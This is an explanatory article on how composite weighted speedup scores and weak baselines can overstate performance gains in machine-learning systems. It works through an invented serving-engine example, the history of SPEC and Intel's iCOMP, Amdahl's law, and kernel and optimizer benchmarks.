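# How composite weighted speedup scores can overstate performance gains in machine learning, and how to check them

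## What a composite speedup score is

A composite speedup score is a single number that summarises how much better one computing system performs than another across several measurements. Developers of machine learning software use such scores to announce improvements ("121% faster"), benchmark organisers use them to rank entries, and buyers use them to choose between products. Calculating the score involves several choices that a reader cannot recover from the final percentage.

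Speedup is the old running time divided by the new running time for the same work. A job that took ten minutes and now takes five has a speedup of 2, written 2×. The old system, including its version and settings, is called the baseline.

An improvement ratio extends speedup to any metric. It is the old value divided by the new one when lower is better, as with time or memory size, and the new value divided by the old one when higher is better, as with a rate. A result above 1 therefore always means an improvement. The units cancel, which makes it possible to average ratios for metrics measured in different units, such as milliseconds and gigabytes.

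A composite score is an average of several improvement ratios, usually with weights. A weight is the share of the score that one metric receives, and the weights sum to 1. With ratios r₁ to rₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, the simplest version is

score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

### An invented example

Suppose a team rewrites its serving engine, the software that runs a language model and answers users' requests. The model produces its answers in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Time to first token, the delay between sending a request and receiving the first token of the answer, falls from 400 to 100 milliseconds. Throughput, the number of tokens the engine produces per second across all users, rises from 1,000 to 1,100. Each later token still takes 20 milliseconds, and peak memory use grows from 40 to 50 gigabytes. The team then picks a weight for each of these four measurements to combine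 them into one score.

| Metric | Baseline | New engine | Improvement ratio | Weight | Ratio × weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to first token | 400 ms | 100 ms | 4.00 | 0.4 | 1.60 |
| Throughput | 1,000 tokens/s | 1,100 tokens/s | 1.10 | 0.3 | 0.33 |
| Time per later token | 20 ms | 20 ms | 1.00 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Peak memory | 40 GB | 50 GB | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 |

The last column adds up to 2.21. The baseline's own score is 1, because every ratio of the baseline to itself is 1. So the team subtracts 1, multiplies by 100 and announces that the new engine is "121% faster".

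The measurements and the sum are correct, and the weights are defensible for a chat service, where people notice the pause before an answer starts. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) puts typical reading speed at about 6 tokens per second. At 20 milliseconds per token, this engine already delivers 50 tokens per second, so few readers would notice if later tokens came faster.

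Still, someone who sees only the headline won't know that one of the four metrics didn't change, another got worse, and throughput rose by only a tenth. The score is 1.21 above the baseline. Time to first token contributes 1.20 of that, throughput adds 0.03, and memory subtracts 0.02. An engine that improved all four metrics by a factor of 2.21 would get the same headline, though it would be a much better engine. It is also odd to call the result "faster" when the average includes memory use, which doesn't measure speed.

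The headline also doesn't state which kind of average was used or what the weights were. A different kind of average of the same four ratios would be lower, and different weights could produce any score from 0.80 to 4.00.

The table itself leaves out the old engine's version and settings, the hardware, the length of the prompts and answers, the number of simultaneous users, and how much the results varied between runs. It also doesn't show how long a complete answer takes, whether the new engine gives the same answers as the old one, or whether anyone outside the team has tried it. Even the best number in the table, time to first token, is ambiguous because it includes the time a request spends waiting in a queue, as *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (2026) points out. A drop from 400 to 100 milliseconds could mean faster computation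 or a shorter queue.

### SPEC's ratios and Intel's index

The method is decades older than its use in machine learning. In October 1988 four computer makers (Apollo, Hewlett-Packard, MIPS and Sun) founded the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, or SPEC, to give the industry a common measure of performance. According to Dixit's *Overview of the SPEC Benchmarks*, testers timed a suite of real programs and took the ratio between each time and that of a reference machine, the DEC VAX 780, which therefore scored 1 on every program. SPEC then combined the ratios using the geometric mean, partly because it gave every program the same weight. The first suite had ten programs, so its overall score, called SPECmark89, was the tenth root of the product of the ten ratios.

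Six of the ten programs behind that number did mainly floating-point arithmetic, meaning calculations with fractional numbers, so weighting the programs equally gave floating point 60% of the weight. Very high results on two of those programs raised some machines' overall scores. When SPEC replaced the suite in 1992, its members voted not to combine integer and floating-point results again.

SPEC still divides the reference machine's time by the tested system's time. In the current suite, CPU 2026, the reference machine is a Lenovo server with a 2019 Ampere chip, which took 37,556 seconds to run a program that plays Othello. A system that takes 2,956 seconds scores 37,556 / 2,956, or 12.70. To measure throughput, the tester runs several copies at once and multiplies the ratio by the number of copies. If the reference machine takes 638 seconds to run one copy and the tested system takes 295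 seconds to run four, the score is 4 × 638 / 295, or 8.65.

Intel's iCOMP index of 1992 is closer to the invented example, because its weights were unequal and reflected a forecast of what users would do. Slater, in *Intel Unveils "iCOMP" Performance Index*, gives the weights as 68% for a general processor test from Ziff-Davis Labs, 25% for SPEC's integer score, 5% for SPEC's floating-point score and 2% for an older floating-point test called Whetstone. Intel set the baseline, the 25-MHz 486SX processor, at 100. It averaged the ratios with a weighted geometric mean, which raises each ratio to the power of its weight and multiplies the results.

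Because Intel published the formula and the component results, anyone can redo the sum. The 25-MHz 486DX ran at the same clock speed as the baseline chip but had a floating-point unit, a circuit for fractional arithmetic that the 486SX lacked. Its four ratios were 1.02, 1.00, 15.00 and 16.76, so

1.02^0.68 × 1.00^0.25 × 15.00^0.05 × 16.76^0.02 ≈ 1.23

which agrees with Intel's published rating of 122 to within rounding. The 15.00 turns out not to be a measurement. Running SPEC's floating-point programs on a chip without the unit was impractical, so Intel took the result for the same chip with the unit and divided it by 15. With a weight of only 5%, that assumption raises the 486DX's rating by about 14.5%.

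Slater's main complaint was that buyers would read a processor index as a forecast for whole computers. The fastest chip in the table, the 66-MHz 486DX2, was rated at nearly three times the baseline. On SYSmark92, which ran real PC applications and so included disk and display speed, it was only 1.78 times as fast.

Four years later Intel revised the index, dropping all the older 16-bit code and adding its own multimedia test. Gwennap's *Intel Updates Its iCOMP* reports the same kind of gap. The new index put a 200-MHz Pentium Pro 120% ahead of a 120-MHz Pentium, while Intel's own tests of 32-bit applications under Windows 95 showed a lead of 55%. Intel replied that the index described the purely 32-bit software that would be common in two or three years. That may have been a fair prediction, but a buyer in 1996 would have been running the software available then. Publishing the weights let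 outsiders find the problem, but it didn't make the weights right for any particular buyer.

### Where such scores appear in machine learning

Composites suit serving engines, whose metrics trade off against each other. *Meta-Metrics and Best Practices for System-Level Inference Performance Benchmarking* (2025) notes that improving throughput typically worsens latency (the time a user waits), and the reverse. A team that reports only one can therefore look good by sacrificing the other. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of commercial model services, uses a composite for price. It blends the prices of input and output tokens, by default in the ratio 3 to 1, and recomputes the blend for other workloads.

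Scores of this kind are also common for GPU kernels, the small programs that each carry out one computation on a graphics processor. Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *FastKernels*, combine a throughput ratio and a latency ratio as

s = (throughput ratio)^λ × (latency ratio)^(1−λ)

with λ, the weight on throughput, set to 0.5 unless the user chooses another value in advance. A change that doubles throughput and also doubles latency scores √2 × √0.5 = 1, so it earns nothing. They then average within each family of models and across the families, which stops language models from dominating the result merely because there are many of them. The default ranking multiplies this speedup by a measure of correctness and by the share of cases in which the kernels worked.

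An optimizer is the rule that updates a model's parameters during training. Researchers usually evaluate a new optimizer by measuring how much less time or computation it needs to reach the same quality as a baseline, which is usually an optimizer called AdamW. A composite speedup score is the average of these measurements over several models or tasks.

Most recently, benchmarks for coding agents have adopted composite speedup scores. These agents are AI systems that edit and run programs on their own, and the benchmarks measure how much they can speed up existing software. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 agents 32 scientific programs to speed up and weighted the programs equally. Its main score is the average fraction of running time saved, so a correct 2× speedup earns 0.5 and a failure earns zero. It also reports the geometric mean of the speedups, with failures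 counted as 1×. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads on time saved, at 67.4%, and Claude Opus 5.5 leads on the geometric mean, at 3.94×, so which agent ranks first depends on the choice of summary. *FormulaCode* (2026) also takes a geometric mean over workloads, and it compares each agent's result with an expert's solution to the same problem.

Most of these benchmarks weight their tasks equally. Even then, whoever picks the tasks also sets the weights, as SPECmark89 shows.

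### The other meaning of "weighted speedup"

In computer architecture, "weighted speedup" is a specific metric for programs that run at the same time on one processor and compete for its memory and caches. Researchers measure each program's speed in instructions completed per clock cycle. They divide its speed in the shared run by its speed when it runs alone, then add or average the results across programs. If two programs run together at 70% and 60% of their solo speeds, the sum is 1.3, so the shared machine does 1.3 times the work of a machine that runs one program at a time.

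The "weight" in this metric is the program's own solo speed, not an importance assigned by hand. In *Restating the Case for Weighted-IPC Metrics to Evaluate Multiprogram Workload Performance*, Eyerman and Eeckhout (2014) called it the most common metric for multiprogram workloads. Michaud had argued that it was inconsistent and favoured unfair sharing, and they replied that it gives each program equal importance.

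Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, objects that the ratios mislead when each design's solo speed is measured on that same design. A design that makes programs much faster on their own can score lower even if it also makes them faster in the shared run, because a bottleneck there keeps the shared speed from rising as much as the solo speed. From here on, "weighted speedup" has the broader meaning used in the invented example, which is any set of improvement ratios against a baseline, combined with chosen weights.

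### Why people want one number

The pressure to publish a composite score comes from real needs, though SPEC's founders had some sympathy with the view that nobody should. Dixit writes that a single number or a single benchmark cannot characterise a computer's performance, and that "pressures exist that force the development of just such a number".

Buying is the plainest one. Intel's *The iCOMP Index*, a background paper for customers, observes that a large company may spend weeks testing a handful of computers, while a non-technical buyer may spend a few minutes on the processor. About two-thirds of the buyers in an Intel survey thought that clock speed directly indicated performance. For them the realistic alternative to a composite was a worse single number, and even a crude index could have corrected that mistake. (Intel also had newer and more expensive chips to sell.)

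Four separate ratios also do not always produce a ranking. If one engine has a better time to first token and another has better throughput, someone has to decide how to weigh the two measures before either engine can be ranked first. A team tracking progress has the same problem when this month's version beats last month's on some measures and loses on others. A composite provides a rule for these mixed results, but its scores are comparable over time only if the rule stays the same. Intel's revision changed the 120-MHz Pentium's score from 1,000 to 100, and SPEC warns that no formula converts results from its previous suite to the current one.

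Engines can also be ranked without weights. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026), a paper on tuning serving engines, recommends an explicit target of serving as many requests as possible while keeping time to first token and time per later token under stated limits for 99% of requests. Engines that meet the limits can then be ranked by how many requests they serve, a single quantity with a physical meaning. Someone still has to choose the limits, but a 200-millisecond limit on time to first token is much easier to compare with an application's needs than a weight of 0.4 is.

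## What the percentage says about total running time

Someone who reads "121% faster" probably wants to know how much sooner the work will finish. The invented engine's composite score doesn't show that. Even a percentage taken directly from measured running times is easy to misread, because people use the same wording for two different quantities and the figure often describes only part of a job.

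### "Faster" and "less time"

A job with a speedup of s is (s − 1) × 100% faster, meaning its speed rises by that percentage, and its running time falls by (1 − 1/s) × 100%.

| Speedup | Percent faster | Percent less time | A 60-minute job now takes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1× | 10% | 9% | 54.5 minutes |
| 1.5× | 50% | 33% | 40 minutes |
| 2× | 100% | 50% | 30 minutes |
| 10× | 900% | 90% | 6 minutes |

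"Percent faster" and "percent less time" are nearly equal for small improvements but diverge quickly as the improvements grow. Time savings can't exceed 100%, so any claim above that must mean "percent faster", which has no upper limit. If "121% faster" did describe a running time, the job would take 55% less time.

Large speedups also save less time than they seem to. Speeding up a one-hour run from 1× to 2× saves 30 minutes, and going from 2× to 10× saves only another 24.

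In an exercise from the University of Utah's lecture slides *Metrics to Evaluate Performance*, a program takes 100 seconds on an old laptop and 70 seconds on a new one. The speedup is 100/70, or 1.43, so the program is 43% faster but takes 30% less time. A reader who interprets "43% faster" as 43% less time will expect it to finish in 57 seconds.

### From one part to the whole job

Suppose a job consists of several parts that run one after another, and the old system takes time T for all of them. Part i takes a share wᵢ of that time, so it lasts wᵢT. If part i gets a speedup of sᵢ, it now lasts wᵢT/sᵢ. Adding up the new times and dividing T by the result gives

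total speedup = 1 / (w₁/s₁ + w₂/s₂ + … + wₙ/sₙ)

which is a weighted harmonic mean of the parts' speedups. The formula looks like a relative of the composite score, but here nobody chooses the weights. Each w is a share of the old running time, which a tester can measure.

Often only one part changes. If it has share w and speedup s, the formula becomes

total speedup = 1 / ((1 − w) + w/s)

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer scientist Gene Amdahl, who presented the argument in 1967. The total speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − w), however large s becomes, because the rest of the job takes as long as before. If a part accounts for 20% of the time, doubling its speed makes the whole job 1.11× as fast, a tenfold speedup makes it 1.22×, and removing the part makes it 1.25×.

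By the same law, the fraction of total time saved is w(1 − 1/s), where w is the part's share of the original running time and s is its speedup. If a developer publishes both the part's speedup and the total saving, a reader can work out w.

All of this assumes the parts don't overlap. If the main processor prepares the next step while the GPU runs the current one, speeding up the preparation may not shorten the total running time.

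### The invented engine again

The time to first token fell from 400 to 100 milliseconds, while each later token still takes 20 milliseconds. Every request therefore finishes 300 milliseconds sooner, which is a smaller share of the total running time when the answer is longer.

| Tokens after the first | Old time | New time | Speedup | Percent less time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.6 s | 0.3 s | 2.00× | 50% |
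| 100 | 2.4 s | 2.1 s | 1.14× | 12.5% |
| 500 | 10.4 s | 10.1 s | 1.03× | 3% |

In the shortest request, waiting for the first token took two-thirds of the total time before the change. In the longest, it took under 4%, so even an instant first token would give a total speedup of only 1.04×.

The speedup for a whole request matches the advertised 2.21 only when the answer has about seven tokens after the first, or a handful of words. For longer answers, "121% faster" overstates the speedup the user gets.

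Companies using the same engine could honestly report very different speedups, each valid only for its own workload. A company that sorts emails, generating a label of only a few tokens for each, could say that requests finish twice as fast. A company that generates long reports would see a gain of about 3%. A third company that processes documents overnight and cares only about throughput would see a 10% increase, so an hour of work would take 54.5 minutes.

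### How much of a kernel's speedup reaches the user

The difference between speeding up one part of a program and speeding up the whole program matters most for GPU kernels, because developers usually time a kernel by itself. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports both figures for a coding agent that improves programs by repeatedly proposing changes and testing them. The agent sped up a matrix-multiplication kernel in Gemini, Google's language model, by 23%, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%.

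According to the white paper, also called *AlphaEvolve*, a large matrix multiplication has to be cut into tiles that suit the chip, and engineers had written a rule for choosing the tile sizes. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule using half of a collection of real input shapes, and the team tested the result on the other half. The 23% is the average speedup over kernels, relative to the engineers' rule.

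It is not obvious which kind of percentage this is. The white paper calls it a "kernel speedup", which suggests 1.23×, or 19% less time. In VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, the DeepMind researcher Alexander Novikov says that the team optimised the kernel's "practical running time" by 23%. That sounds like 23% less time, which would be a speedup of 1.30×. Amdahl's law then puts the kernel's old share of training time at about 5% on the first reading and 4% on the second. These are rough figures, because the average may not weight each kernel by the time it takes. On either reading, though, deleting the kernel entirely would have saved only around a twentieth of the training time. (One percent is still a lot of money when the job is training Gemini.)

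A kernel with a larger speedup can improve overall performance less. *Kernel-Smith* (2026), which describes another system for generating kernels, reports on two kernels accepted by the maintainers of open-source serving engines. One replaced a bookkeeping routine in SGLang and ran 4.78× as fast as the old code. Across 24 combinations of batch size and text length, it reduced full-request latency by a median of about 0.5%, which implies that the old routine took less than 1% of the request time. The other kernel, in LMDeploy, chooses which sections of a DeepSeek model handle each token. It ran 1.36× as fast as its predecessor but raised throughput by 1.85% to 3.00%.

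When a kernel takes up most of the running time, much more of the gain survives. Jeon and Yoo (2026), in *GraniKV*, worked on requests that all begin with the same long text, such as a chatbot's standing instructions. An ordinary engine reads its stored data for that text again for every request, at every step. Their system reads it once for all of them. In a test of the kernel alone, with 256 requests, this was 15.6× as fast. The kernel had been taking 60.1% of the time spent generating tokens on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so Amdahl's law predicts

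1 / (0.399 + 0.601/15.6) ≈ 2.29

and the measured gain in throughput was 2.16×. The ceiling was about 2.5×, so there was little left to win from this kernel.

The prediction was much worse for a 32-billion-parameter model split across four GPUs. The kernel's share was almost the same, at 59.1%, and the law predicts a 2.24× speedup, but throughput rose by only 1.57×. Jeon and Yoo attribute most of the gap to the kernel itself. Splitting the model leaves each GPU with less of this work to batch together, and they estimate that the kernel ran only 2.6× as fast inside the engine. They calculated that figure from the measured throughput gain, so it is a plausible explanation and not a separate measurement. The case shows why it is risky to use a kernel's isolated speedup as s in the formula, which requires the speedup the kernel achieves in the running system.

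Some gains depend on the stage of the request, as they do for the invented engine. Huang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *KernelShift*, had the model Claude Fable 5.1 rewrite 18 kernels for two language models running on an Arm server processor. By themselves the new kernels averaged 1.5× the speed of the existing ones in llama.cpp, a widely used program for running such models. Processing the prompt became 1.30× to 1.57× as fast, while generating the answer became only 1.04× to 1.10× as fast. (The 1.57 can exceed 1.5 because 1.5 is an average over kernels, and the ones that take the most time may have improved more.)

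For one of the two models, running on 16 processor threads, the first stage became 1.30× as fast and the second, generating the answer, became 1.05× as fast. A request that had spent half its time on each stage would be 1.16× as fast overall. One that had spent 90% of its time generating the answer would be 1.07× as fast.

Timing the complete system directly avoids these calculations. *FlashInfer-Bench* (2026) swapped kernels of different speeds into SGLang and found that a faster kernel lowered the latency of whole requests. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, *RealisticTritonBench*, around such tests. They collected 31 kernel-writing tasks from code changes that the maintainers of PyTorch, vLLM and SGLang had accepted, and gave them to four language models from late 2025 and early 2026, one of them in two modes. They put each generated kernel into the framework its task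 came from and, if it passed all its unit tests, compared its time to first token and time per later token with those of the human expert's code.

The average speedups were 1.058× for the first token and 0.961× for later ones. These are relative to the expert's finished version, so 1 means as fast as the expert's code, and a result slightly below 1 could still be faster than the code the expert replaced.

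The average of 1.058× for time to first token is above 1 only because of GPT-5.4, which scored 1.375×. The other four results average 0.979×. The paper calls GPT-5.4's result unrepresentative because so few of its kernels were correct. It passed all the unit tests on only 11 of the 31 tasks.

GPT-5.4's kernels also slowed later tokens to 0.895× their original speed. With the invented engine's old times of 400 milliseconds for the first token and 20 milliseconds for each later one, those two ratios would lengthen a 10.4-second request to about 11.5 seconds. A headline of "37.5% faster to first token" would be correct, but the user would wait about 10% longer for the complete answer.

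### What "up to" hides

An "up to" figure is the best result in a set. It doesn't show how many results there were, what a typical one was, or whether any were worse than before. The team with the invented engine could truthfully advertise requests "up to 4× faster", but a request would be that much faster only if its answer ended after the first token.

Google DeepMind's announcement credits AlphaEvolve with "up to a 32.5% speedup" for FlashAttention, a kernel that computes attention. Attention is the step in which a language model relates each token to the others. The white paper gives a 32% speedup for the kernel in one configuration of one model, and 15% for the code that prepares the kernel's inputs and handles its outputs. If those two pieces run in sequence, their combined speedup is between 15% and 32%, depending on how the old running time was divided between them.

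In the SGLang tests of the bookkeeping kernel, "up to 1.75%" would also be accurate, but that was the best of 24 results and more than three times the median. In one test, the new version was 0.35% slower.

The range of results can be far wider. Jeon and Yoo describe their system as reaching up to 2.16× the usual throughput, a figure measured when requests shared about 16,000 tokens of opening text. With the same model and number of requests but only 512 shared tokens, it ran at 0.97×. With a 14-billion-parameter model and 512 simultaneous requests, it fell to 0.70×, a loss of 30%. They list this among the paper's limitations and advise operators with such workloads to leave the system off. A buyer who saw only "up to 2.16×" would not know that the software could slow their service down.

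## What the new system is compared with

An improvement ratio depends on the baseline as much as on the new system. A speedup of 2× can mean that the developers halved the running time, or that they chose a baseline that took twice as long as it needed.

In the invented example, suppose both engines support prefix caching, which saves the engine's work on opening text that many requests share. The new engine has the feature on by default. The old engine has it too, but the team left it off. Turning it on cuts the old engine's time to first token from 400 to 125 milliseconds. If the other three measurements stay the same, the first improvement ratio falls from 4.00 to 1.25, and the composite score becomes

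0.4 × 1.25 + 0.3 × 1.10 + 0.2 × 1.00 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 1.11

The headline drops from "121% faster" to "11% faster", although the new engine is exactly as fast as before.

The original ratio of 4.00 was the product of two gains. Prefix caching accounts for 400/125, or 3.2×, and everything else in the new engine accounts for 125/100, or 1.25×. A customer running the old engine with caching off would see the first token arrive four times as fast after switching. But they could get 275 milliseconds of that 300-millisecond reduction just by turning on caching in the old engine.

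A new system's speedup over a stronger baseline equals its published speedup over the weaker baseline divided by the stronger baseline's speedup over the weaker one.

### Identifying the baseline

To identify a baseline, a reader needs its name, version and settings, the date of the test, and some idea of how much effort went into tuning it. "Faster than PyTorch" gives only the name. PyTorch, a widely used framework for building and running neural networks, has an ordinary mode and a compiled mode, works at several levels of numerical precision, and changes with each release. Any of these differences can affect speed by more than the claimed improvement.

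*PTXBench* (2026), a test of how well language models write kernels using low-level GPU instructions, is much more specific about its baselines. It compares the models' matrix multiplication kernels with version 13.1.0 of NVIDIA's cuBLAS library. It compares one type of attention kernel with version 0.6.14 of the FlashInfer library and the others with version 9.20.0 of NVIDIA's cuDNN. Anyone with the right GPU can install those versions and repeat the timing.

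Readers can't check a speedup over a baseline described only as "existing solutions". Even an exact version can be a poor baseline if it is old. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for Huawei's AI chips, gives the example of an unchanged kernel that was 2× as fast as last quarter's reference software but is only 1.4× as fast as this quarter's. A speedup that was accurate a year ago may therefore be out of date.

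Comparisons with an old system's default settings are harder to judge, because many people do run software with its defaults. But developers tend to choose defaults that work on many machines, while a team presenting a new system has usually tuned it for the test machine. The measured speedup then combines the benefits of the new design and the tuning, and the old system might have gained just as much from being tuned. The best evidence on this comes from optimizers, because two groups have retrained models with AdamW and its rivals after tuning all of them.

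### Tuning AdamW as carefully as its rivals

An optimizer has settings, called hyperparameters, that the user must choose. The most important is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's parameters. The best values differ between optimizers, and finding them means training many models. Researchers who invent an optimizer have a stronger incentive to do this for their own method than for AdamW.

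Ranganath's survey *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) notes that optimizer papers also differ in model size, data, hardware and much else. This makes it hard to tell whether a reported gain comes from a better optimizer or from a difference in tuning.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026) lists ten optimizers with published speedups over AdamW: one of 1.4×, eight of 2× and one of 3×. Several of the studies that reported these speedups took AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate in that recipe and made AdamW up to 2× as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. A new optimizer that was no better than a well-tuned AdamW could therefore have looked twice as fast.

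Giving every optimizer the same settings doesn't solve the problem. Weight decay, for example, shrinks the model's parameters slightly at each step. AdamW works best with a weight decay of about 0.1, while Lion, a quite similar optimizer, needs about 0.6. Using either value for both would put one of them at a disadvantage.

The study covers 11 optimizers, including AdamW. For each one, the researchers started from settings close to those in its original paper and changed one setting at a time, keeping a change if it lowered the model's final loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen) by more than 0.003. They stopped when no change did. As models and datasets grew, they retuned only the settings whose best values shifted with scale. At 1.2 billion parameters even that took too much compute, so they predicted the best settings from the trend in the smaller models. They checked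 the prediction with one full search for AdamW at that size, which improved the loss by no more than 0.003.

They measured speedup by comparing how much training text each optimizer needed to reach the same loss. They fitted a curve showing how AdamW's loss falls as the amount of text grows, used it to estimate how much text AdamW would need to match another optimizer's loss, and divided that by the amount the other optimizer had used. If an optimizer needs 10 billion tokens to reach a loss that AdamW reaches with 14 billion, its speedup is 1.4×.

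The largest measured gain was on the smallest models, with 130 million parameters, where the best optimizers were about 1.4× as fast as AdamW. The gain fell to about 1.3× on models of 300 to 520 million parameters and to only 1.1× at 1.2 billion. At that largest size, it made no visible difference on standard tests of the trained model's abilities. The average score was 67.0 with Muon, one of the fastest optimizers, and 67.2 with AdamW.

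Even the 1.1× speedup may save little or no time, because it measures training text rather than hours. Muon and the other leading optimizers do extra matrix arithmetic at each step. Wen and colleagues put this overhead at under 10% in a good implementation, but an overhead close to 10% would cancel almost all of a 1.1× gain. They also extrapolated their curves to a model with 7 billion parameters and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW. That model is far larger than any they trained, so the prediction is weak evidence about large models.

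Two of the older claims show how much the treatment of the baseline mattered. Soap's inventors had tuned AdamW separately, and their figure of 1.4× came closest to what Wen and colleagues measured. Sophia's inventors had also tuned AdamW's learning rate and claimed a 2× speedup, but Wen and colleagues found no significant advantage on models below 500 million parameters. The Sophia team's software didn't fully shuffle the training data, which weakened the baseline by making AdamW work best with a much lower learning rate than it needs with shuffled data.

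In a parallel study, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained about 2,900 models of up to 720 million parameters, using roughly 30,000 GPU hours. They compared the final losses without converting them into speedups. On the 720-million-parameter model, the optimizers AdEMAMix and MARS still beat a tuned AdamW by a wide margin, in both short and long training runs.

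Soap beat AdamW only in runs of up to about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for how much text to use. AdamW overtook it in longer runs. Semenov and colleagues also trained a 583-million-parameter model in a setup close to that of Soap's inventors, whose settings came from popular training software. They let the learning rate fall to 1% of its peak instead of 10%, raised the weight decay and removed an extra term from the loss. With those changes, AdamW won even in the shorter run. So settings taken from popular software can make a baseline weak.

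The two studies disagree about Soap, whose advantage grew with longer training in Wen and colleagues' tests, and they also rank Muon and MARS in opposite orders. Wen and colleagues attribute this second difference partly to batch size, since the other group did most of its tuning with much smaller batches, which suit MARS. They add that the other group carried over learning rates from smaller models to larger ones, and that higher rates would have worked better. That may be right, but both groups make the same complaint about earlier papers. Both studies find that some optimizers beat a well-tuned AdamW, and Wen and colleagues report that AlgoPerf, a competition between training methods, found this too. Neither study supports a general claim of a 2× speedup.

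### A faster mode that the baseline left off

KernelBench is a widely used test of whether language models can write fast GPU kernels. The model gets a piece of PyTorch code and has to write a faster replacement. The speedup is PyTorch's running time divided by the replacement's. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that KernelBench's usual baseline had the same weakness as the old engine in the invented example.

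The missing feature was an arithmetic mode called TF32. PyTorch normally stores a number in 32 bits, of which 23 hold its digits and the rest hold its sign and scale. When TF32 is on, the GPU keeps the full range of scale for the numbers it multiplies but only 10 bits of digits, or about three decimal digits. This lets it use its Tensor Cores, circuits built for multiplying matrices, which can run large multiplications up to 8× as fast.

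NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have supported TF32 since the A100 in 2020, and one line of code turns it on in PyTorch. KernelBench timed PyTorch with TF32 off. A language model could therefore get credit for a large speedup by writing a kernel that only switched to TF32, even though any user could get the same gain with that one line.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with TF32 enabled in the baseline and stricter correctness checks on the kernels. KernelBench has 250 problems: 100 single operations (Level 1), 100 short chains of operations (Level 2) and 50 complete model architectures (Level 3). The researchers dropped three Level 2 problems whose correct answer is always zero. Seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Moonshot AI each made five separate attempts at every problem, and the kernels ran on NVIDIA H200 GPUs. A model's score was the geometric mean of its speedups,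 using its fastest correct attempt at each problem and excluding problems it never solved.

Kernels from the best model, GPT-5.5, went from 43% faster than PyTorch under the old protocol (1.43×) to 12% slower under the new one (0.88×). The other six models scored between 0.47× and 0.80×, and no model averaged above 1× at any level. GPT-5.5 still beat the stronger baseline on 53% of the problems, but it was slow enough on the others to bring its average below 1×.

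Most of the fall came from the baseline. At Level 2, turning on TF32 in the baseline lowered GPT-5.5's score from 1.67× to 0.88×, and the stricter checks lowered it only slightly more, to 0.85×. The checks mattered more at Level 1, where they lowered the score from 1.37× to 1.17×, and the new baseline then lowered it to 0.90×. This makes sense because TF32 speeds up only matrix multiplication and convolution (a related operation common in image models), and many of the single operations in Level 1 involve neither.

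The corrected comparison may penalise the models too heavily, however. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it penalises a model for using NVIDIA's own library for matrix multiplication, which is often sensible. In one of their case studies, a Level 2 problem, GPT-5.5 left the multiplication to the library and merged the four operations after it into one kernel. The result ran at 0.21× the speed of the baseline. They estimate that those four operations had taken only 0.15 of the original 0.95 milliseconds, and the same approach reached 1.70× in BF16, a 16-bit format. A likely explanation is that the generated code was still multiplying at full 32-bit precision while the baseline used TF32. If so, a user could fix the slowdown with the same line of code that sped up the baseline, and part of the fall to 0.88× comes from a setting rather than from bad kernels.

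BF16 allows a fairer comparison because PyTorch uses the Tensor Cores for it by default. In BF16, GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63× at Level 2 and 1.12× at Level 3, though it stayed at 0.90× at Level 1. Zhang and colleagues explain the improvement with what is essentially Amdahl's law. Multiplication takes less time in BF16, so the operations around it take up a larger share of the total, and merging them saves proportionally more. The old 1.43× was inflated, but these results are a reason not to treat 0.88× as the limit of what the model could do.

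All of these results come from models that Zhang and colleagues tested in May 2026. Each attempt was a single answer, so the model couldn't run its kernel, see how slow it was and try again. Later results look better. In September 2026, *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal) reported independently verified speedups over PyTorch on 22 of 56 Level 1 problems for a frontier model, with a median of 1.235×.

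The same month, *KernelOPT* (Poddar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) reported results for a system of agents that repeatedly write, time and revise kernels. The tests used all 250 problems, the same type of GPU, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had averaged 0.61× in Zhang and colleagues' test. With the agents, the model averaged 1.23× against a stronger kind of baseline, compiled PyTorch. The two averages aren't strictly comparable. When its code fails or runs too slowly, the system goes back to the compiled original, as a sensible user would, and counts the problem as 1×, so bad kernels can't lower its average.

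### Choosing among baselines

Someone testing a new kernel can choose from at least four kinds of baseline, and each one answers a different question.

| Baseline | What the comparison shows |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary PyTorch | How much faster the kernel is than plain code that nobody has optimised |
| Compiled PyTorch | Whether the kernel beats what an automatic tool can produce |
| Expert code | Whether the kernel should replace the software that people already deploy |
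| The hardware's theoretical limit | How much room for improvement is left |

Ordinary PyTorch runs each operation as soon as it reaches it, usually with a separate kernel for each. PyTorch's compiler, which a user invokes with torch.compile, analyzes the program as a whole and generates kernels that combine several operations, so the GPU doesn't have to write every intermediate result to its main memory and read it back. KernelOPT's agents do much the same thing, so a speedup measured against ordinary PyTorch includes gains that the compiler would have produced anyway.

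Poddar and colleagues timed both versions, which makes it possible to see how large that credit is.

| KernelBench level | Compiled PyTorch over ordinary | Agents over ordinary | Agents over compiled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (single operations) | 1.22× | 1.72× | 1.40× |
| 2 (chains of operations) | 1.56× | 1.79× | 1.15× |
| 3 (complete models) | 1.43× | 1.56× | 1.07× |

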